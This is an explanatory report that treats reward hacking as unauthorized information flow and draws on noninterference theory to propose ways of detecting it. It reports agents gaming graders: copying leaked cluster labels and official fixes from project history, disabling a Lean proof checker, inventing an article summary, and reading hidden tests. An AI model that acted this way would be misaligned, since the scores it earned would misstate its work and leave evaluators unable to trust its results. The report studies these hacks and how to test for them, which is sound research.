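# Reward Hacking as Unauthorized Information Flow: What Noninterference Captures and What It Misses

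## Reward hacking and the channels a designer means to close

Reward hacking, which many researchers also call specification gaming, is behaviour by which an AI system earns a high score without doing the job the score is meant to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compares it to a student who gets the answers right by copying a classmate's homework instead of learning the material. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens while a system is in training. Others, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes, apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, during training or after it. This report uses the broader sense because most of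 the cases below come from tests of finished systems.

The system is usually an agent, a language model that can run commands, open files and search the web as well as write text. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, and in practice the policy is the trained model. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes the setting in which such an agent learns as a task, a place to act and a reward. The reward is a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. The grader computes this number, and may be a set of software tests, a comparison with a reference answer, a second model acting as judge, or a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, and it uses the same kind of number as a score.

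*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to monitor benchmark tests, describes two runs on Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work. Both runs received the full score of 1.00, but the grader went wrong in a very different way in each.

In one task, the agent had to sort a telecom company's noisy billing records into clusters of related records. The grader's files contained the correct clusters, called labels, and the designers meant to keep these files from the agent. But a public copy of the task in an online repository included the labels. The agent found the copy, downloaded the label files, and converted them to the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests.

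The other task asked for a proof in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a mathematical argument. The agent submitted source code that switched off this check, and offered as its proof an expression that the kernel would have rejected. The grader ran separately, out of the agent's reach. It applied the submission and rebuilt the project from scratch, as its designers had planned. The rebuild succeeded because the submission had disabled the check that the verdict depended on.

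A channel is any route by which the state of one part of a system can affect another part. Lampson (1973) used the word in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where he asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program leaked none of it. Besides obvious routes such as files and messages, he included the bill for the service, since the program could encode data in the amount, and the load that the program put on the machine, since another program could measure it. The bill was a legitimate channel that could carry more than the customer had agreed to, while the load was not designed to carry information.

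In the billing-records run, information flowed from the label files into the policy. The files' contents determined what the agent submitted, and if they had sorted the records differently, the submission would presumably have changed to match. In the Lean run, information flowed from the policy to the grader. The agent learned nothing the designers wanted to hide, but its submission changed how the grader reached a verdict, when it should only have supplied the proof to be judged. The submission was a legitimate channel, much like Lampson's bill, and it carried a change to the checker along with the proof. In computer security terms, the billing-records run was a failure of secrecy, which concerns who can learn protected data, and the Lean run was a failure of integrity, which concerns who can influence trusted data.

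A permitted channel is one that the designer meant the agent to use, such as the task text, the billing records or the reward itself. A forbidden channel is one that the designer meant to close, whether or not anyone did. The public copy of the labels was a forbidden channel even though the task allowed the agent to use the network. An agent has exposure when a forbidden channel is open to it, even if it never uses that channel. Zheng and colleagues found another accepted run on the same billing task in which the agent built its clusters from the visible records and earned the same reward as the run that copied the labels. The submitted file does not record how the agent produced it, so a grader that looks only at the file cannot tell the two runs apart.

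### A thesis in three premises

These cases suggest that a reward hack is a success that depends on a channel the designer meant to close. Parts of this definition are already in use. Zheng and colleagues hold that a run should be labelled an agent violation only when its trace shows "forbidden-channel use". *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants the correct answer in a hidden file and flags any agent that reads it, treating "retrieving rather than computing the answer" as the fault. No paper seems to define reward hacking explicitly in these terms, though a fuller search might find one, so the definition below is assembled from security theory and recent work on benchmarks.

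1. A designer can write down the intention behind a task as a list of closed channels.
2. An agent draws on a channel when the channel's contents causally affect what the agent does.
3. A success is a reward hack if and only if it draws on a closed channel.

People do write such lists. The configuration file that Zheng and colleagues give for the billing task marks the labels as forbidden and the records as allowed. It permits network access but forbids the published copy of the labels by name. Any such list may be incomplete, however. Lampson thought it unlikely that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents in many environments, describes answers leaking through feedback text, error messages, mounted files, version history, the network and the model's own memory of its earlier training. Code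 review had missed many kinds of fault in those environments, which were discovered only when agents ran in them.

A list can also name the right place but be vague about which acts are forbidden there. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), one prompt told agents not to read the contents of a certain folder, and the model GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the scripts in it might still be allowed. Researchers also disagree about what belongs on the list. That benchmark counts reading the tests as a hack, whereas *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts editing the test files but not reading them.

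Under the causal premise, an agent uses information when that information influences its actions, whatever its motives. An agent that opens a file and ignores it has not used it. The evidence for influence is often a resemblance between the information and the agent's output. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reproduces a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched a software project's history, found the official fix for the bug it was working on, and wrote the same patch, including the explanatory comments. An independent author would be unlikely to write the same comments, so the match is strong evidence that the fix influenced the patch. Influence is still inferred here, because it depends on what the agent would have done if the history had contained something else.

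Read strictly, the causal premise also fails to cover the Lean run, because the agent affected something it should not have, but no closed channel's contents affected what it did. A defender of the thesis has to either add a corresponding clause for channels that run from the agent to the grader or accept that the thesis covers only half of what Zheng and colleagues call reward hacking.

The "if and only if" in the thesis means that every success through a closed channel is a hack and that there are no other hacks. The second claim looks more vulnerable to counterexamples. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a batch of small jobs, one of which had an empty file in place of its description, and told them that the evaluation would check only loosely for an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article that did not exist. There was no hidden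 answer to copy, and the prompt had disclosed how weak the check was. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which an agent had a clue about how the correct output began and invented a constant, without justification, that made its own output begin the same way. The paper counts this as reward hacking, along with a case in which an agent fetched the original of the test file it had to write. The copying fits the thesis, but the invented constant fits only if the designer meant to withhold the clue.

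The main rival account needs no closed channels. It treats reward hacking as what an agent has an incentive to do when the reward departs from the designer's intention. Krakovna and colleagues trace the behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls it "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives", a proxy being the measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the formal version, which compares how the proxy and the true reward rank policies. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, use a graph of causes and effects to identify the incentives. If a recommender system's score depends on how users react, and their mood affects how they react, the system can gain by influencing their mood. This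 account applies even if nobody forbade anything, and it readily covers the made-up summary. It is less helpful for the billing task, because the agent that copied and the agent that did the work faced the same reward and so had the same incentive.

### The repository example

A small example allows an exact comparison of the two accounts. An agent has to repair a bug by choosing one of four candidate fixes, of which exactly one, F, is right. Before the agent sees any evidence, each fix has probability 1/4 of being F. The agent receives a bug report, R, which names the right fix with probability 0.7 and each of the three wrong ones with probability 0.1. The project's history, H, contains the right fix, so H = F. The agent submits a choice, A, and the grader awards 1 if A = F and 0 otherwise. The designer intends the agent to work from the report, so the report is a permitted channel and the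 history is a forbidden one that has been left open.

An agent that has only the report does best by submitting the fix it names. By Bayes' rule, that fix is right with probability (0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, so the agent's average score is 0.7. An agent that copies from the history scores 1 every time. Average scores over many tasks can therefore be used to identify the copier, but a single success cannot, because the two agents submit the same fix and both score 1 in 70% of tasks.

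Real benchmarks have had this fault. SWE-Bench-Pro gives an agent a software project as it stood before its developers fixed a bug. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that the public version still included the project's later history, which contained the fix. They compared it with a version that had identical working files but no later history. Without that history, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.66 points and that of GPT-5.4 by 3.32. Other models' scores barely changed, although they had the same access to the history. The leak helped agents much more when they knew where to look. When the prompt told two Qwen models to inspect the history, they scored 17 and 21 points higher than they did without it. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar leak in a benchmark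 of 300 tasks in several programming languages. Removing the later history there lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.0 points, and none of the eight models tested scored higher afterwards.

How often agents exploit such openings depends on the model and its instructions. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the tests or a hidden solution in 14 of 88 runs under one prompt, and in none of 88 when the prompt told it not to read the folder. For GLM-5.2, the counts were 22 and 4. Cheating may be declining among the leading companies' models. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

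The agent in the repository example need not know that it is cheating, and "cheating" may be the wrong word. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) deliberately left the full history in place for one bug, in a program that strips dangerous code out of web pages. The bug report mentioned that an earlier bug had come back. The agent looked up the earlier bug in the history, found a commit (a recorded change) containing just the edit it needed, and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues call this a perfectly reasonable strategy and say that a human developer would have done the same. They attribute the leak to the benchmark, and argue that a success rate is meaningful only relative to the information the agent could access. Here the bug report, a permitted channel, led the agent to the history. Whether a channel is forbidden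 depends on what the designer meant, which an agent may have no way of finding out.

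## Noninterference, and what it says of an agent

Even after a designer has settled which channels are closed, the thesis needs an exact definition of what it means for a closed channel to affect what an agent does. Computer security already has one. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted to state what a secure system must prevent without describing how it does so. They called one group of users noninterfering with another if what the first group does with certain commands "has no effect on what the second group of users can see".

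Older models of security specified who may read and write each file. A system can follow such rules and still leak information. Ryan's *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* gives the example of a user with low clearance who tries to create a file under a name that a highly classified file already has. The system refuses, and the refusal reveals that the classified file exists. Noninterference covers this case because it concerns the effects users have on one another, by whatever route.

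### Deleting actions and comparing outputs

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the definition in a form that many later authors have followed. He models a computer as a machine that is always in some state. When somebody performs an action a in state s, the machine returns output(s, a) and moves to a new state, step(s, a). Each action belongs to a domain, such as a user or a group of users with the same rights, and dom(a) is the domain that performs a. The designer specifies which domains may interfere with which. (Rushby calls this specification a security policy, which is unrelated to an agent's policy.)

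Let α be any sequence of actions, performed by any mixture of domains. For a domain v, purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a domain that may not interfere with v. Let run(s₀, α) be the state that the machine reaches by performing α from its initial state s₀. The machine is secure when, for every α and every a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

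Rushby compares the final action a to an experiment. A domain performs a, looks at the result, and tries to learn something about what happened earlier. The machine is secure if no such experiment can distinguish the full sequence from the purged one.

The machine in Ryan's file example fails this test. It has two domains, High and Low, and High may not interfere with Low. High creates a file called "plans", then Low tries to create a file with the same name and the machine refuses. Purging the sequence removes High's action, so Low's request succeeds. The outputs differ, so the machine is not secure. A standard repair is to let each clearance level have its own file called "plans", so that Low's request succeeds in both cases.

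### Three conditions that make proof practical

The definition covers every possible sequence of actions, which makes it nearly impossible to check directly. A machine with ten actions has 10²⁰ sequences of length twenty. Goguen and Meseguer's later unwinding theorem replaces the search through sequences with conditions on single steps. The analyst first sorts the machine's states into classes that look the same to Low. For the case of High and Low, van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, state the conditions as follows:

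- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same to Low, any action by Low produces the same output in both.
- **Step consistency:** if two states look the same to Low and Low performs the same action in both, the resulting states also look the same to Low.
- **Local respect:** an action by High leads to a state that looks the same to Low as the state before it.

A machine that meets all three conditions is secure. The proof compares two copies of the machine that start from the same state, one performing the full sequence of actions and the other the purged sequence. Both copies perform each of Low's actions, and step consistency keeps their states looking the same to Low. Only the first copy performs High's actions, and local respect ensures that Low sees no change. At the end, the two states still look the same to Low, so by output consistency Low's final action gets the same result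 in both.

For a machine with a thousand states and ten actions, this takes at most about ten million comparisons for a given sorting of the states, however long the sequences are. Rushby also proves the converse, that every secure machine has some sorting that meets the conditions, so a machine with no such sorting is insecure. In the file example, local respect requires the states with and without High's "plans" to look the same to Low, but Low's request gets a different answer in each, which violates output consistency.

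### Comparing two runs

A second version of the definition compares two runs. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that receives a high input and a low input at each step and produces a high output and a low output. The system has noninterference if any two input sequences with the same low inputs lead to the same low outputs. Ryan points out that this is the usual mathematical idea of a function that does not depend on one of its variables: f(h, l) = f(h′, l) for all h, h′ and l.

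For a deterministic machine, the two versions are equivalent. Removing the high inputs from two runs with the same low inputs leaves the same purged run, so if each run matches its purged run, the two match each other. Conversely, the second version implies the first because the purged run is one of the runs it compares.

The two-run version suits agents better because the secret in an agent's workspace is usually the content of a file, not something a user did. Deleting the file also changes more than its content. For example, an agent may behave differently just because it notices that the project history is missing. Replacing the content leaves everything else the same.

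Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can submit different fixes on the same inputs. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. Probabilistic noninterference, as Tschantz and colleagues define it, requires any two input sequences with the same low inputs to give the same probability distribution over low outputs.

Some earlier extensions to systems with random behaviour considered only which outputs were possible. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, shows why this is too weak with a system that, on a low user's command, prints either an earlier secret input or a random string of characters. Any string might appear whatever the secret is, so the system passes this test even though it is plainly insecure. Similarly, in the repository example, suppose an agent copies the fix from the history half the time and otherwise picks one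 of the four fixes at random. It could submit any of the four whatever the history contains. But it submits the history's fix with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 and each of the others with probability 0.125, so changing the history changes the distribution.

Wittbold and Johnson found another gap, which van der Meyden and Zhang describe. A system can pass a test that requires every sequence of High's actions to be compatible with everything Low might see, yet still let High control what Low sees by choosing its actions strategically. This gap matters less when the secret is in a file, which cannot react to the agent, than it would if a second agent held the secret.

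Some runs never finish, which complicates the comparison further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a small programming language for writing agents and prove in Lean a noninterference theorem for every program in it. Their theorem allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else. It requires that the two distributions could be made equal by letting more of the unfinished runs finish. They first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but that definition turned out to be wrong.

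This limits how much the secret can affect the output. Garby and colleagues measure the gap between two distributions by adding up the differences in probability over all outputs and halving the total. They prove that the gap is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with another, the gap is at most 3 percentage points. The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that often fails to finish.

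### The agent, its environment and its grader

Rushby's machine has users and commands but no agents or graders, so applying the definition to reward hacking requires deciding what corresponds to each part of the machine. The assignment here is new but simple. In the repository example, the secret input is the content of the history, H. The permitted input is the bug report, R, and in a real task it would also include the instructions and the source code. The output is the submission, A. The policy and the environment are both inside the machine, and the grader receives the output.

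Examining the policy alone would be a mistake. Tschantz and colleagues met a similar problem when they studied how Google uses information about visitors to choose advertisements. Google might pass information about a visitor to an advertiser, which might then change what it sends to Google. The combination would then have interference even if Google alone has none, so Tschantz and colleagues treat Google and its advertisers as one system.

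A policy on its own turns text into actions, and the secret reaches it only through the environment. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the task descriptions were a permitted channel and did not contain the official fixes, but they did contain the identifiers of proposed code changes, which agents could use to find the fixes in the leftover history. An agent might also ask a helper model to suggest a repair, and the helper might search the history. The agent's submission would then depend on the history's contents even though the agent never opened the history itself.

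The submission is a better choice of output than the grade. If the grade were the output and the grader's reference answer were the secret, every working grader would have interference, because the grade ought to change when the reference answer changes, even if the submission stays the same. With the right answer fixed, a change to the history can alter the grade only by altering the submission, provided that the grader does not read the history itself.

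The unwinding conditions are of limited use for the policy because they require sorting the machine's states by how they look to Low, and nobody knows how to do this usefully for the internal states of a large trained network. The conditions are more useful for the environment. If nothing the environment returns to the agent depends on the history, the submission cannot depend on it either, whatever the policy is. Proving this would establish that the agent had no exposure to the history. If the agent can access the history, whether there is interference depends on the policy, and researchers have to test for it experimentally.

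### The channel and the truth it carries

In the repository example, the history always matches the right fix, so two questions are easy to confuse. The first is what the agent would have submitted if a different fix had been right. The bug would then have been different, the report would probably have named a different fix, and an honest agent that relies on the report would probably have submitted something else. The second is what the agent would have submitted if only the history had been different. The honest agent would then have submitted the same fix, since the bug and the report would not have changed.

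Only the second question is about the forbidden channel. If the secret were the right answer itself, every competent agent would violate noninterference, because a competent agent's answers depend on what is true. The secret therefore has to be the content of the history, separate from the truth it records. The definition compares all possible inputs, including those in which the history names a wrong fix. The benchmark never produces such cases, so somebody has to create them by writing a false history.

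Correlation cannot replace this comparison, because even an honest agent's submission correlates with the history. Identifying one of four equally likely fixes takes 2 bits of information, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The honest agent submits the right fix with probability 0.7 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the submission still needs, on average, 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(10) ≈ 1.36 bits to identify the right fix. The submission therefore carries about 0.64 bits about the right fix, and so about the content of the history, although the agent never looked there.

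McLean distinguishes the sharing of information from its flow. Under nondeducibility, a security model he discusses, no information flows between two sets of data if every possible value of one is compatible with every possible value of the other. This condition is symmetrical, so it cannot show which way information flows. It would also make an honest agent's result depend on the bug report. The honest agent passes here because any of the four fixes could still be in the history after it submits. But if the bug report always named the right fix, the submission would rule out the other three, and the same agent would fail.

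McLean also describes a system that must record data in a secret audit file before anyone can write the same data to an ordinary file. The content of the secret file therefore predicts what will appear in the ordinary file. But the secret file has no influence on the ordinary one, since both take their content from the user's data. McLean concludes that a breach requires "both a statistical dependency and a causal dependency". Similarly, an agent's honest bug fix can match the one the developers wrote earlier because both were working on the same bug.

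McLean's own condition is that the earlier high data should not help predict the next low data once the earlier low data are known. It works well in the repository example. Once the report is known, the history does not help predict the honest agent's submission, but it supplies the remaining 1.36 bits for an agent that copies from it. The test depends on a complete record of the permitted inputs, however. A real agent also reads and runs the source code, and if an analyst left the code out of the record, an honest agent's submission would still correlate with the history. McLean is cautious for a similar reason, since his condition assumes that the analyst knows every object in the system and its past values.

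The experimenter avoids this difficulty by changing the history while holding everything else fixed, which breaks the link between the history and the truth. Tschantz and colleagues prove that probabilistic interference is the same as a causal effect of the high inputs on the low outputs.

Goguen and Meseguer set aside cases where someone infers unauthorised information from authorised information. This omission is a serious gap for an army protecting its plans, but an advantage for a benchmark, because the agent is supposed to work out the hidden answer from the permitted evidence.

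Noninterference can also be too strict. Ryan gives the example of encryption. Changing a secret message changes the encrypted text, so there is interference, but a reader without the key learns nothing if the encryption is good. Similarly, an agent that has read the history might add a comment to its code or rename a variable without becoming more likely to pass the tests. If the output is the full text of the submission, this counts as interference, but the history did not cause the success. Because the thesis is about successes, it makes more sense to treat the choice of fix as the output and ignore the wording.

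### Four policies

The following four policies face the same task, and the history is open to all of them, so all four have exposure.

| Policy | What it submits | Average score | If only the history changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solver | The fix named in the report | 0.7 | Same submission |
| Copier | The fix in the history | 1.0 | Submission changes to match |
| Idle reader | The fix named in the report, after reading the history | 0.7 | Same submission |
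| Checker | Its own answer from the report, or the history's fix if the two differ | 1.0 | Submission changes to match |

The Claude Sonnet 4.6 run in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* looks like the copier's, since the agent confirmed that the current code lacked the official fix and then copied that fix.

Noninterference from the history to the submission holds for both the honest solver and the idle reader. A monitor that flags any agent that opens the hidden file, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does, would flag only the idle reader. This may be justified, because the idle reader might have disobeyed an instruction, but the history did not affect the idle reader's score. Zheng and colleagues likewise give different verdicts to a task that merely exposes a path and a run that exploits it. They note that the agent in the Lean run also tried to edit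 a saved copy of earlier build results, but it abandoned the attempt and the edit never became part of its submission.

In practice, idle readers may be rare, or at least hard to recognise, because once the fix is in a model's context, the text the model works from, it can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Garby and colleagues' language takes the cautious approach of labelling a conversation according to the most sensitive material that has entered it. Every later response inherits that label, whether or not the material affected it.

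Benchmark results cannot easily separate these types either. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used the command for displaying a recorded change in 5.33% of task instances, but removing the later history lowered its score by less than that. It may have been able to solve some of those tasks anyway, or the changes it displayed may not have helped. The models whose scores barely changed could be honest solvers or idle readers. They could also be copying fixes for bugs they could have repaired themselves, because a submission can change while its score stays the same. A nearly unchanged average score is therefore not enough to establish noninterference.

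The checker and the copier both always submit the fix in the history, although the checker looks more respectable because it does its own work first. The checker's own answer matches the history's in 70% of tasks, and it abandons its answer for the history's in the other 30%. The two agents are therefore the same function of the report and the history. Noninterference cannot distinguish them because, as Ryan says, it treats a system as a black box. This seems right for measuring skill, since both agents score 0.3 more than the report alone would allow, and the whole gain comes from the history. If the checker read the history but always kept its own answer, it would satisfy noninterference, like the idle reader.

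The checker's use of the history is easy to miss when the two answers agree, because the checker copies nothing. But it still uses the history when it decides whether to keep an answer. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a system that protects agents by tracking where their data come from. In their example, a program skips an instruction when an account balance is high. The value of a flag then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL still treats the flag as public because the instruction that would have changed its label never ran.

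Individual runs of the checker are harder to judge. Suppose the report names the right fix, the history agrees, and the checker submits it. If the history had named a different fix, the checker would have submitted that one and failed. If there had been no history, it would presumably have submitted the same fix and succeeded. So this success depends on the history when we compare it with a run given a false history, but not when we compare it with a run given none. Over many tasks, both comparisons show that the checker's success depends on the history, because without it the checker fails the 30% of tasks in which the report is wrong.

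Noninterference gives an exact meaning to the claim that an agent draws on the history, but it does not settle whether a particular success came through the history. Ryan explains that one cannot test for noninterference by examining each run separately, because it concerns how a system's possible behaviours relate to one another. The thesis, however, classifies individual successes, and Zheng and colleagues apply the label "agent violation" to single runs. To classify a particular success, an evaluator also has to choose which alternative run to compare it with.

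## Testing whether success came through a forbidden channel

To find out whether a success depended on the project history, an evaluator can change the history and see whether the agent's submission changes. This is the right experiment because, as Tschantz and colleagues prove, interference is equivalent to causal effect. They use Judea Pearl's definition of an effect. With the other inputs Z held at z, X has an effect on Y if setting X to some value x₁ gives Y a different probability distribution from setting X to some other value x₂. "Setting" X means overriding whatever normally determines it. A system has probabilistic interference if and only if, for at least one fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs have such an effect on the low outputs.

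In the repository example, X is the history, Z is the bug report and Y is the submission. There is interference if the history affects the submission for even one bug report. An agent that consults the history only when the report is vague therefore still shows interference, but an evaluator who tried only clear reports would miss it.

### What an outsider can establish

Tschantz and colleagues could not read the program Google uses to choose advertisements or return it to an earlier state. They prove that under these limits, any method that ever reports interference is unsound, meaning that it can give false positives. Suppose a method reports interference based on a system's outputs for some inputs. A second system could play back the same outputs whatever inputs it receives. The second system has no interference, but the method would have the same evidence and report interference again.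 Any method that reports noninterference can also be wrong, because a system can show no interference on every input the method tests but show it on an untested one.

People who evaluate agents are usually in a better position, because they can restore the workspace from a saved copy, start the same model again and change only the history. If the agent were deterministic, two such runs with different submissions would prove interference. But models' outputs are partly random. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) warns that the outputs of company-hosted models may vary between identical calls even at the setting meant to remove this randomness. The second impossibility result also remains a practical problem, since nobody can try every possible history.

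Tschantz and colleagues propose randomized experiments as the remedy. In one, they started ten copies of a web browser and randomly chose five to visit websites about cars while the other five waited. All ten then collected advertisements from a newspaper's website. The researchers counted the car advertisements that each group received and took the difference.

They judged the difference with a permutation test, which asks how often a difference at least as large would appear if the same ten browsers were grouped at random:

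p = (number of groupings with a difference at least as large as the observed one) / (number of all groupings).

There are 252 ways to choose five browsers out of ten, so the smallest possible p is 1/252, or about 0.004. In 18 of 20 repetitions, p was below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The same design works for the repository example. An evaluator runs an agent ten times on one task with the same report. In five runs, chosen at random, the history names the second fix, and in the other five it names the third. The test statistic is how many more times the agent submits the second fix in the first group than in the other. An agent that copies the fix from the history submits the second fix in all five runs of the first group and in none of the others, so p = 1/252. An honest solver submits the same fix all ten times, so the difference is zero for every grouping and p = 1.

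The evaluator should count runs rather than pieces of output. Tschantz and colleagues also compared groups of browsers that they had treated identically, where a good test should rarely find a difference. The permutation test found a difference in 1 of 20 comparisons, but a chi-squared test that treated every advertisement as independent evidence found one in 12 of the 20. Advertisements shown to the same browser tend to resemble each other, as do lines in the same patch, so an evaluator who counted each copied line separately would make the same error.

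The permutation test assumes noninterference and can only produce evidence against it, so a large p-value is not evidence of noninterference. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that an analyst would need a theory of how the system works to demonstrate noninterference.

### False entries

Long before anyone defined noninterference, mapmakers used a simpler test. They added a fictitious street to a map, and if a rival's map showed the same street, the rival had copied it. Leak investigators have given each suspect a slightly different version of a secret document and checked which version reached the newspapers. Google once planted unusual results for certain searches and then saw Bing return them too. Tschantz and colleagues treat such tests as information flow experiments without a control group. Instead of a control group, the evaluator uses the known probability that the false entry would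 appear by chance as the p-value.

In the repository example, the evaluator could choose one of the three wrong fixes at random and write it into the history. An honest solver would submit that fix with probability 0.1, whereas a copier would always submit it. One match is therefore only moderate evidence, but an honest solver would match on all three of three separate tasks only once in a thousand times. A wrong fix that is a common mistake would make a poor trap, because honest solvers would often submit it too.

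Some recent benchmarks work this way. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that any success implies cheating. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, gives a plausible but wrong confirmation code to an agent that makes a mistake in a booking. Different mistakes lead to different codes, so the code an agent submits shows which mistake it made.

### Removal and replacement

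An evaluator can remove the history or replace its contents, and the choice affects the result. In the repository example, the copier scores 1.0 with the history intact. If the evaluator removes the history, the copier has to rely on the bug report and scores 0.7. If the evaluator instead replaces the recorded fix with one drawn at random from the four, the copier submits that fix and scores 0.25.

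An agent's reliance on a channel is the fall in its expected score when unrelated contents replace the channel's real contents. The copier's reliance is 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75. The replacement contents must be unrelated so that they don't mislead the agent. If the evaluator always planted a wrong fix, the copier would score 0, which is worse than blind guessing, and the extra loss would come from the evaluator's choice of fix.

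Suppose, more generally, that an agent copies from the history in a share c of tasks and otherwise submits the fix named in the report, which is right with probability r. Its scores are then:

- history intact: c + (1 − c)r
- history removed: r
- history replaced: c/4 + (1 − c)r

Removal lowers the agent's success rate by c(1 − r), which depends on both how often the agent copies and how much it needed to. Replacement lowers it by 3c/4, which depends only on how often the agent copies. With r = 0.7, an agent that copies in half of its tasks loses 0.15 from removal and 0.375 from replacement.

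The difference is greatest when the bug report is always right. Either the history or the report is then enough for success, which philosophers call overdetermination. Removing the history doesn't lower even a full-time copier's success rate, because it can use the report instead, but replacing the history still lowers that rate by 0.75.

| Policy | How often the report is right | History intact | History removed | History replaced |
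|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solver | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Copier | 70% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Honest solver | Always | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Copier | Always | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Redundant sources of this kind occur in practice. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents repeatedly told others, falsely, that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had believed this and asked the agent again. With the full conversation, 58% of the answers were false. Removing the single message that seemed most necessary to the false belief lowered this only to 50%, because other messages made the same claim. Removing the full set of messages that the researchers' method selected lowered it to 2%. An evaluator who removed only one message at a time might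 have concluded that no message mattered much.

Removing a channel completely can also be hard. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to a library catalogue. The model downloaded the project's public repository, searched the history for the official change and took the finished files from it. Deleting the history from the agent's workspace would have left this route open.

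Replacement fits the thesis better than removal because the causal premise concerns the channel's contents, and replacement changes only those. If the grader does not read the history itself, a fall in the average score after replacement implies interference. Removal shows how much of the score would have remained with the channel closed, which benchmark maintainers need to know to correct published scores. But the fall in score after removal can be far smaller than the amount of copying. For example, the falls that Gupta and colleagues measured on SWE-Bench-Pro estimate how much the leak had raised scores, not how often models copied.

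Reliance also differs from materiality. Information is material if the best possible policy would gain from having it. When the report is always right, the history is not material, but the copier still relies completely on the history.

Sometimes an evaluator can run a removal test after the agent has finished. *Invitations to Search* (2026) planted a file whose presence made the test program report full marks, then removed the file and reran 25 finished solutions against the real tests. All 25 passed, including two by agents that had read the file. Those two solutions did not need the file to pass, but the rerun could not show whether reading it had affected how the agents wrote them.

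### Copying, checking and deferring

The checker, which drops its own answer whenever the history disagrees, gets the same scores as the copier in both tests (1.0, 0.7 and 0.25). It submits what the copier submits, with or without the history, so no experiment that changes these inputs and looks only at the submissions can tell the two apart. An evaluator would need evidence about how the agent worked, such as a log of its actions.

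A different kind of checking does make a difference. Suppose an agent can test one fix before submitting, and the test reliably shows whether that fix is right. With the true history, the agent tests the recorded fix, finds that it works, and submits it. This is the same fix the copier submits, and it scores 1.0. Without the history, the agent tests the report's fix and, if it fails, guesses among the other three. Its average score is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8.

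With a randomly replaced history, the agent tests the recorded fix first, which is right a quarter of the time. If that fix fails, the agent submits the report's fix, unless the two are the same, in which case it guesses among the other three. Its score is 0.25 + 0.75 × (0.7 + 0.1 × 1/3) = 0.8, so its reliance is 0.2, compared with 0.75 for the copier. Replacement can therefore distinguish an agent that tests the recorded fix from one that copies it, even when the original benchmark cannot. However, low reliance does not show that an agent ignored the history.

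Deferring to a source may be sensible. The checker scores higher by relying on the history because the history is right more often than the report. Ravikiran and Vohra make a similar point about their own experiment, in which the models had no way to detect that the source they relied on was invented.

### Experiments with planted answers

Several recent studies plant a wrong answer and count how often models adopt it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with several kinds of hints. For each question, Young chose one wrong answer at random and used it in every hint. In one hint, the answer was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, which makes the forbidden channel explicit. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the planted answer.

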